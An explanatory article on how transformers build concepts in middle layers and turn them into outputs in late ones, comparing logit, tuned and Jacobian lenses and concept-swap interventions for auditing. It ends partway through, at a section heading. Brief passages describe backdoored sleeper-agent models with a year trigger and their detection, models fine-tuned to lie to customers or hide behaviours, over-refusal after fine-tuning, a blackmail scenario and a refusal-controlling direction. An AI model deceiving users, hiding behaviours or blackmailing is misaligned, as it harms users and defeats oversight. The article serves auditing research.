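# How language models form concepts in earlier layers and turn them into answers in later ones, and what this means for auditing honesty and refusal

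## How information moves through the layers of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every fragment that could come next. Almost all current models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers with the same design but different learned weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often study, has 32 layers. OpenAI's older GPT-3 has 96.

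Different layers of a language model do different work. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model can form a pattern for "spider" in its middle layers and convert it into "8" in later layers, without ever outputting the word "spider". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks compute their outputs, have built several methods for observing this process. Because the work is split across layers, an auditor who wants to check a model's internals for dishonesty or unwarranted refusals has to decide which layers to examine.

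### One position, from input to output

*Week 1*, the opening notes of a Northeastern University course on interpretability, uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for teaching interpretability methods to non-experts, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At this point the vector for the last token, "the", holds information about that word but nothing about jazz.

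Each layer does two things to that vector. First, attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "the", each head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and copies it to the position of "the". Information about "Miles" and "Davis" can reach the end of the prompt this way.

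The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. For example, an MLP might supply the step from a trumpeter's name to his instrument.

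Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so one layer performs the update

x′ = x + attention + MLP

where x is the vector entering the layer. Attention works from x at this position and the earlier ones, and in the standard design the MLP works from x + attention. (Models also rescale the vector before each component uses it, a step called layer normalisation that most written formulas leave out.) If we apply the update layer after layer, the final vector is a sum of the original embedding, every attention output and every MLP output along the way. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and there is one at each token position.

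After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The model makes such a prediction at every position, although only the last one is needed to continue the text. If "trumpet" is chosen, the program running the model appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

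### Why later layers can use earlier results

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the first full statement of the view that the residual stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and writes to it by adding a vector. Because layers write by adding, what one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

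In toy models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found a small mechanism in which the later layer uses information that the earlier layer wrote to the channel. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Smith" and "Anna" appears again later. In the earlier layer, a head at the position of "Smith" has recorded that the preceding token was "Anna". In the later layer, a head at the new "Anna" attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "Smith". The researchers call this later head an induction head, and they found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

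Many such messages have to share one vector, which is possible because it has many dimensions and each head uses only a small part of them, often 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces without interfering. Researchers can calculate how strongly a later layer picks up what an earlier one writes by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found evidence that early layers wrote features into small subspaces that later layers read. Space in the vector is still limited. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the vector has dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads remove old information to make room.

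*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the stream at a middle layer also changes what every later layer adds, because those layers compute non-linear functions of their input. The final stream is still a sum, but most of its terms have changed, so the result is not just the original stream plus the vector. Researchers therefore need to measure the effects of a middle-layer intervention, since the architecture does not guarantee them.

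A concept representation is a pattern in the residual stream, often a direction in the vector space, that stands for an idea whether or not the model outputs the corresponding word. The readout is the computation by which later layers turn that pattern into output tokens. Separate terms are useful because identical patterns can lead to different outputs if the later layers have different weights. Roughly the first third of the layers count as early, the band after it as middle, and the last layers before the output as late.

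### From base model to assistant

The weights come from training, which has stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is usually called a base model, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A base model continues text, so it may treat an instruction as the opening of a document and continue writing it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a side-by-side comparison.

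Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on instructions paired with the responses developers want. Preference training uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. *Position* (2025) describes its common objective as widening the gap in log-likelihood between the preferred response and the rejected one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns from human rankings to score responses, and the language model is then trained on those scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of a family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation, which skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers often add a further stage for mathematics and code, which uses a program such as a unit test to check responses instead of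 preference comparisons, a distinction Verma (2026) draws in *What Broke & Why*. A model that has been through some or all of these stages is called a post-trained model.

Many of the experiments in this field fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, giving W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters and γ is a constant. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets typical of post-training, provided the corrections covered the MLPs and not just attention. Developers usually add corrections to layers throughout the model, so we can't infer from the use of LoRA at what depth a new behaviour arises.

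### Probes, lenses and interventions

Researchers can show that a model's internal state contains information about a property by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from that state. For example, they could run a thousand film reviews through a model, save the residual stream at layer 16 for each, and train a probe to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. If the probe does well on new reviews, the layer-16 state contains information about sentiment.

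A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can also score well by memorising noise. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task as one safeguard, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

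A lens converts a middle-layer state into words. In the simplest version, the researcher applies the unembedding to that state, as if the network stopped at that layer, and ranks the resulting tokens. For "Miles Davis plays the", the top token changes with depth from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". Lens readings are easy to over-interpret. When a model translates from French into Chinese, its middle layers often decode to English words. This suggests that the model passes through English on the way, but the reading alone can't establish it. The Northeastern course notes point out that the unembedding learned mostly from English data and might render almost any vector as English.

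To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and watch the output. Activation patching does this by copying a state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues take two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". They rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing its state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. When they use the layer-20 state from "Tower", the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris". But a lens on that same state ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third.

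Ablation removes something instead. In the film-review case, a researcher could take the direction w that the probe found and subtract from each state h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the model now gives hostile reviews five stars when asked for a star rating, it was relying on that direction. If the ratings stay the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route. Such redundancy is common in transformers. Researchers can also ablate whole components. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads damages the ability to learn from context.

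To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of some direction v to its internal state h, giving h′ = h + αv, and check whether the output changes as expected. A common choice for v is the average state on one kind of prompt minus the average state on another. Success shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, though it may do so by a path the model does not normally use.

### Concept, readout or both

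Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and it begins to refuse ordinary questions about bleach. Training may have changed the concept, so that a question that used to produce a housekeeping pattern in the middle layers now produces one for danger, which the rest of the network processes as before. Or training may have changed the readout, so that the middle layers still produce the housekeeping pattern but the late layers now convert it into a refusal. Training could also have changed both.

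The same question arises when a fine-tuned model gives customers false answers, such as "This product was never recalled" about one that was. If training altered only the readout, the middle layers may still encode the recall, and an auditor with a good probe there would find a mismatch between what the model represents and what it outputs. If training altered the representation itself, the probe would match the output, so the auditor would not detect the problem, and "lie" may no longer be the right word for the answer.

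Some evidence suggests that an auditor can find and check a behaviour at one site. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", a type of model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods. These sleeper agents behave normally when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and follow a hidden harmful policy when it indicates 2024. As a detector, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a single direction in the residual stream, computed from question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. None of these pairs contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the detector separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. Researchers have also found a single direction that can turn refusals on or off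 in many models.

Late layers receive everything from earlier ones through the residual stream, so the states at any one layer boundary, taken across all positions, contain all the information the remaining layers will use. Auditors can build an alarm on these states without having to explain what sets it off. Tracing a behaviour through the whole network is slower and rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a traced mechanism typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

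The same survey warns, however, that finding where something happens in a model does not explain how it happens. A component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism, and a direction that controls refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) adds an objection specific to fine-tuning. A researcher may find an important change in a fine-tuned model's late stack (the layers from some chosen layer to the output). That change might work on the base model's upstream state (the residual stream entering those layers), or it might need earlier layers that changed along with it. Researchers cannot tell which is true by localisation inside the fine-tuned model alone and have to compare it with the base model.

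Other recent results make it hard to choose one part of the model to examine. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that predictions settle in later layers in instruction-tuned models than in base models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that the final layer's MLP contributes more to refusal than any other layer's MLP in 11 of 12 configurations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) distinguishes what a refusal decision draws on from how the model commits to it, and treats both as varying between models.

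The two positions conflict more over negative findings than positive ones. A probe at one layer can detect a sleeper agent even if nobody knows how the hidden policy works. But when an auditor runs a single-site test (a measurement or intervention at one layer, direction or component) and finds nothing, they need some reason to think the behaviour would have shown up at that site before concluding that the model lacks it. Whether it would have shown up there depends on where fine-tuning changes the model.

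## Translating middle layers into words: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Researchers mainly use three lenses. All of them finish with the model's own unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the middle-layer state first. The logit lens, described earlier, leaves the state unchanged. The tuned lens applies a map trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, and the Jacobian lens applies a map calculated from the later layers themselves. For the same state, the logit lens might return a meaningless fragment, the tuned lens the answer the model is about to give, and the Jacobian lens a concept the model never outputs. An auditor therefore has to know which lens produced a reading before drawing conclusions from it.

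### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. If h is the state at some layer, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token scores highly when its row points in a similar direction to the normalised state.

The model's final state is h plus everything the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the logit lens sets all those later additions to zero. Near the end of the network few additions remain, so the approximation is close. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final output with depth. The tutorial article *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4b,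 an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At lower layers the top tokens are fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens worked much worse on some other models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose's team could not get interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token at that position.

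Even where the readings make sense, they can be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the lens at a middle layer and once using the model's real output. An unbiased lens would give matching averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. By the same measure, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. A logit lens at a middle layer therefore favours certain tokens whatever the text is about. An auditor who finds "danger" near the top of a reading should check whether it also ranks high for unrelated text, such as a recipe.

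These problems arise because the logit lens assumes that every layer uses the output's coordinates, which the architecture doesn't require. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that a layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. Belrose's team found signs that the coordinates drift across layers in Pythia 12B, where the statistics of the hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart. They also found a few dimensions with extremely high variance, which were spread unevenly over the layers and could distort a reading by themselves.

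### A concept stored in a rotated direction

To illustrate the problem, suppose a model's state has only two numbers, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it has no normalisation step. At the output, a state pointing along the first axis means "spider" and one pointing along the second means "carpet". In the middle layers, however, the model stores the idea of a spider along the second axis. The later layers then rotate the state a quarter-turn clockwise, which takes (x, y) to (y, −x).

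On a prompt about webs, the middle state is h = (0, 2). The logit lens multiplies it directly by the unembedding. A corrected lens first applies the quarter-turn, which gives (2, 0), and then multiplies the result by the unembedding.

| Token | Its row in the unembedding | Logit lens, reading (0, 2) | Corrected lens, reading (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0 (11%) | 2 (87%) |
| carpet | (0, 1) | 2 (79%) | 0 (12%) |
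| the | (−1, 0) | 0 (11%) | −2 (2%) |

The logit lens returns "carpet" with high confidence, although the state contains no information about carpets. Someone reading only the table's third column would have no reason to suspect an error, because "carpet" is an ordinary word.

In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance, and the later layers do far more than rotate. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each estimate a matrix to replace the quarter-turn, using different evidence.

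### The tuned lens

Belrose's team learn the correction from the model's outputs. Their lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

where A is a matrix and b a constant vector, and each layer has its own pair. The researchers freeze the model, run ordinary text through it, and adjust A and b until the lens's distribution is as close as possible to the model's final one. Training starts from A = identity, which is the logit lens, and takes 250 steps. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the true next word, the lens has little incentive to learn facts that the model lacks.

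The tuned lens predicts text better than the logit lens. On the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, it had lower perplexity at every depth, meaning that its predictions better fit the text that actually follows. It also removed most of the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. A further experiment tested whether the lens relies on information that the model also relies on. Ablating the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens's output tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output as well.

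In the two-number model, this training would recover the quarter-turn if states like (0, 2) usually came before the word "spider". If some other word usually followed, the trained lens would return that word instead.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the correction from the effect of a middle-layer state on what comes after it. Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the state at layer ℓ and position t and let the rest of the model run. The final state at position t′, which may be the same position or a later one, will shift a little. For a small enough δ, the shift is approximately a matrix times δ:

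shift in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the middle state.

The Jacobian depends on the prompt and the positions, so Gurnee's team average it over all of them:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

They use a thousand passages of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. The result is one fixed matrix per layer, and the lens computes

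softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged. To see why, recall that each layer adds an update F to the state. Its derivative is therefore I + F′, where F′ describes how the update responds to a change in the state. If we follow a single position and ignore attention from other positions, the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the end is the product of these terms:

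(I + F′_last) × … × (I + F′_ℓ+1)

If no later update depended on the state, every F′ would be zero and the product would be I. In the last few layers the product is close to I, so the two lenses agree there. In the two-number model the product is exactly the quarter-turn, and the Jacobian lens gives the right-hand column of the table.

Averaging over contexts matters because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes how a state is used in the current context with its general effect across contexts, a distinction Huang and Wang (2026) describe in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. Suppose one prompt is about a spider on a carpet, and the later layers' Jacobian maps (0, 2) to (2, 1.6), which raises both "spider" and "carpet". In another prompt, the text has made carpets unlikely, and the Jacobian maps (0, 2) to (2, −1.6). The average of the two results is (2, 0), which keeps the link to "spider" that the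 prompts share and drops the effect on "carpet" that was specific to each.

An average can also lose information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is only accurate close to the state where it was calculated, and that the mean of many Jacobians need not behave like any of them. If half of all contexts turned the state clockwise and half turned it anticlockwise, the average would be a matrix of zeros and the concept would not appear in the lens's output. The lens also multiplies the whole state by a matrix that describes small changes, and whether this approximation is good enough has to be tested by experiment.

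So far the lens has been fairly robust to the details of the averaging. Averaged over only 10 prompts, it outperformed both older lenses in tests by Gurnee's team, and the remaining 990 prompts improved it modestly. Holding the attention patterns fixed during the calculation, or taking medians instead of means, also changed little. The released code differs slightly from the published formula. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each passage, whose states are atypical. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's magnitude comes from a state's effect on its own position, its near neighbours and a few specific positions elsewhere. It proposes leaving the rest out of the average as noise, which may improve the lens.

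*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes a Jacobian lens reading as content that the model could put into words in a suitable context. The reading is not a forecast of the next token, because the lens's matrix includes effects on later positions. A concept can rank first at a middle layer even on a prompt where the model never outputs it.

### Does the tuned lens skip the working?

Gurnee's team argue that the tuned lens's training makes it a poor tool for finding unspoken concepts. In one of their prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 must identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens's top token changes with depth from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" sometimes appears further down its list, below words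 that predict the output.

The researchers then tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each of which required a known intermediate concept that did not appear in the prompt and was not the next token. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhyme planning and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. Those were the two sets in which the researchers read the state just before a full stop or a line break, where a lens that predicts the next token shows little except punctuation.

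In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector b. Without b, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. Because b is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens improved its predictions in these layers mainly by learning which tokens are common, not by reading the state better.

These findings are consistent with Belrose's results. When Gurnee's team measured how closely each lens matched the model's actual next-token distribution, the tuned lens did best at every depth and the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Belrose's team treat each layer as revising a running prediction, and they want a lens whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they are reliable estimates of the model's output. Such a lens is the right tool for finding how early a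 model's answer could be predicted. They also used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injection attacks, often with near-perfect accuracy.

The same calibration is a drawback for an auditor who suspects that a model holds a concept it does not express, because a perfectly calibrated lens would return only what the output already shows. Barez and colleagues take a similar view, treating the tuned lens as a way to find out what a model is likely to predict and the Jacobian lens as an attempt to find out what it is computing.

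### Comparisons by other researchers

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from its inventors at Anthropic, working largely on their own models. Other groups have since tried it on open-weight models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on one such model for the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In the Gemma example, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appears in the Jacobian lens's list at layer 21 and tops it from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens gives anything related. This is one prompt, but it fits the pattern in Claude, where the Jacobian lens has its clearest advantage between about 38% and 58% of the depth. From about 62%, the two lenses give increasingly similar readings.

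In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) made a more demanding comparison using Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model with 32 layers. They gave it questions containing a false claim, such as how many people live in "London, capital of France", and collected 29 answers in which the model went along with the falsehood. They then checked whether each lens ranked the true name among its top ten tokens at any layer between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens did so in 25 of the 29 cases, and the logit lens in 21.

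Four cases are too few to establish a difference (p = 0.125), and all four were near the cut-off. The true name ranked eighth or ninth with one lens and between 17th and 21st with the other. In the first third of the network the lenses disagreed more often, but in both directions, which looks more like noise than an advantage for either lens. The comparison lacks a false-alarm rate for either lens. A prompt that mentions France might push "Paris" into the top ten through association, whether or not the model represents the claim as false.

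Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to tell true premises from false ones. At the same depths as the lenses, it detected the false premise in 14 of the 29 cases. At its best layer, 32% of the way through the model, it detected 18 but wrongly flagged 4 of 20 prompts with no falsehood.

Davide and Collovà's intervention results differ from those of Gurnee's team, who found that ablating a concept's Jacobian direction disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction on two-step questions. In Minerva, ablating the direction for the false name brought back the true one in 13 of 25 cases with the Jacobian lens and 12 with the logit lens, which uses the plain unembedding, according to an automatic text match. For the logit lens, this result counts against the claim by Barez and colleagues that the older lenses are largely unsuited to interventions.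 Depth may explain the difference, because Davide and Collovà intervened only in the band where the two lenses nearly coincide. Their result is therefore weak evidence about earlier layers.

A refinement called the J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, changes how the average is taken. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters of similar states, calculates a separate average Jacobian J_i for each, and combines them as

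J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + … + w₈J₈

The method fits the weights to puzzles with a known intermediate step, such as "heart" when the prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that give incoherent readings get small or negative weights. The method also uses a modified backward pass that stops noise from building up across layers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all of these except the tuned lens on a different task. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, decoded the difference between the new and old weights into tokens, and checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely helped when they combined the layers, because it raised the same irrelevant tokens at many layers. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the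 ordinary Jacobian lens in 11. Its weights had been fitted to puzzles unrelated to hidden behaviours, which makes the gain more convincing. But when they decoded differences in activations instead of weights, both Jacobian lenses gave mixed results.

### Using one lens on two models

To study what fine-tuning changed, researchers often fit a lens to the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. This can work well. Belrose's team fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte less accurate than a lens fitted to Vicuna itself, and on a set of assistant conversations the two did not differ significantly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a Jacobian lens to the base version of Olmo-3-7b and applies it at layers 7, 15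 and 23 of the base model and three post-trained versions.

The choice affects which kind of change an auditor can detect. J_ℓ summarises all the layers after ℓ. If the auditor keeps J_ℓ and the unembedding fixed, any difference between the two models' readings of the same prompt must come from the state at layer ℓ, and therefore from training that changed the representation. But a fixed lens cannot detect a change in the readout. If fine-tuning had altered only the late layers of the first section's model, which began to refuse questions about bleach, the base model's lens would return the same housekeeping words as before, and the auditor might conclude that nothing had changed. A refitted lens would include the new late layers, but then a difference in the readings could come from the state, the later layers or both, so it makes sense to run both versions.

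### One token at a time

All three lenses return only single tokens, but many concepts have no single-token name. For "prompt injection", a lens can at best list "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to join them. For "blackmail", in a scenario where Claude could threaten an executive, the Jacobian lens returned the fragment "black", which on its own could be read as a colour. Huang and Wang note that even an everyday word like "bicycle" is a single token in one model's vocabulary when a space comes before it and two tokens otherwise. To reduce the problem, they represent each concept by a set of related tokens. The Minerva study avoided the problem by using only single-token answers. Such tests favour names common enough to have their own token, so they probably make lenses look better than they would in a real audit.

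Gurnee's team tried to extend the method to whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, their template lens averages the states that occur just before the model would say the word. It then computes

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average state for word w, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ describes how the states vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The direction t_w separates contexts that lead to w from those that lead to other words. This lens decoded "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full, and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words became longer. But the template lens is fitted to upcoming words, much like the tuned lens, and it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in the same way. Researchers also have to choose its vocabulary in advance, so it cannot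 reveal a concept that nobody thought to include.

A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate. "User", "lie" and "detect" might mean that the model has detected a lie by the user, or that it plans to lie to the user without being detected. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee's team do not know whether these come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a short name, or from real content that they failed to recognise.

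An empty reading is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the middle-layer state that corresponds to one token. Gurnee's team call these directions J-lens vectors, and define the J-space as the set of states that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a typical state accounts for at most 10% of its variance. The rest may include information that the model uses but the lens cannot turn into words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and it is still unclear whether those layers contain nothing the model could verbalise or the lens cannot read their format.

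### What a reading leaves open

A lens reading, like a successful probe, does not show that the model uses the concept. This is true even of the Jacobian lens, because the causal effects used to compute its matrix are averaged over other texts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore treats its lens readings as descriptive, not as evidence that the model uses the concepts.

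The Minerva study shows that there can be a wide gap between what a probe decodes and what the model uses. At its best layer, the linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. But when Davide and Collovà ablated the probe's direction between layers 19 and 29, they restored the true answer in none of the 25 cases. Ablating the Jacobian direction for the false name in the same layers corrected 11 of the 25, as judged by human annotators, and ablating a random direction corrected none.

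Lens vectors also allow a more precise test than ablation, in which the researcher exchanges one concept for another. Take the J-lens vectors for a source token and a target token, such as "spider" and "ant", and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The researcher first calculates how much of each vector the state contains:

c = V⁺h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which is needed because the two vectors are usually not at right angles and a simple dot product would count their overlap twice. The researcher then swaps the two numbers in c to get c′ and writes the difference back:

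h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

The swap changes only the part of the state that lies in the plane of the two vectors. In the two-number model, the J-lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1) and the vector for "carpet" is (−1, 0). The state (0, 2) contains two units of "spider" and none of "carpet". The swap changes it to (−2, 0), the later layers turn that into (0, 2), and the model now outputs "carpet".

If swapping one concept for another changes the model's answer to fit the new concept, the model was using the original concept, or at least something along the same direction. If the answer stays the same, the lens may have correctly read a concept that didn't matter for the task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often when the model had to continue the text as when it had to name the language, but swapping it for "French" changed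 the model's output only when it had to name the language.

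## How an unspoken concept becomes an answer

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the Jacobian lens finds "spider" in its middle layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swap the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token position, and the model then answers "6".

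The researchers changed only the animal, and the later layers supplied the matching number of legs. Here, the spider pattern is the concept representation, and looking up the number of legs is part of the readout.

The method also works when the model is planning ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 already has "fight" in its state before it starts the second line, and it ends that line with "the coming fight". When Gurnee's team swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another test, they asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English concepts "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

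### Fifty two-step questions

For a larger test, Gurnee's team used 50 factual prompts, each with a known intermediate step that the model does not output. They swapped the true intermediate concept for a random one from the same category, and counted the swap as a success only if the answer matching the new concept became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and on 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

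These results could also arise if the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", which it might because spiders and the number eight often occur together in text. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then remove some "8" and add some "6", and the later layers would not have to look up the number of legs. If so, the concept swap should work at the same depth as a direct swap of "8" for "6", because both would act through the same part of the state.

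The researchers compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. At the median, the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in depth than the answer swap. The model therefore uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This rules out the possibility that the concept swap works mainly by inserting the answer along with the concept, although a small overlap between the two could still contribute. The comparison covers only trials where the swap succeeded.

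Arithmetic provides a stricter test. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can work out 21, then 42, then 49. When Gurnee's team internally replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the model's top prediction became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the top prediction became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Inserting the same number produced two different results, so an answer hidden in the direction for "63" could not explain both.

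The steps also happen at different depths. In Opus 4.5, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. To check these depths without using lens vectors, the researchers averaged the model's states separately over prompts where the first result was 21 and prompts where it was some other number, then added the difference between the two averages to the state at one layer. This flipped the answer at around 71% and had no effect earlier or later. The equivalent change to 42 worked at around 79%. An auditor who tested for the first result only at 50% or 90% would have missed it, even though the model depended on it.

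### One concept, many questions

If later layers read a concept from the middle layers, the same swap should work whatever the question. Gurnee's team swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, its language and its continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

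At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none of 48. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. The best predictor of success was how closely the unmodified state aligned with the lens vector for the original concept. Many swaps may therefore have failed because the lens vector poorly matched how the model stored the concept.

The number results may arise because the model processes small numbers without using the verbalizable part of its state, or because it stores them along directions that differ from those for the number tokens. Similarly, in the sum above, swapping the operands 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, while swapping the results 21 and 42 changed it completely. A failed number swap is therefore poor evidence that a model is not using the number.

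### The part of a concept that drives the answer

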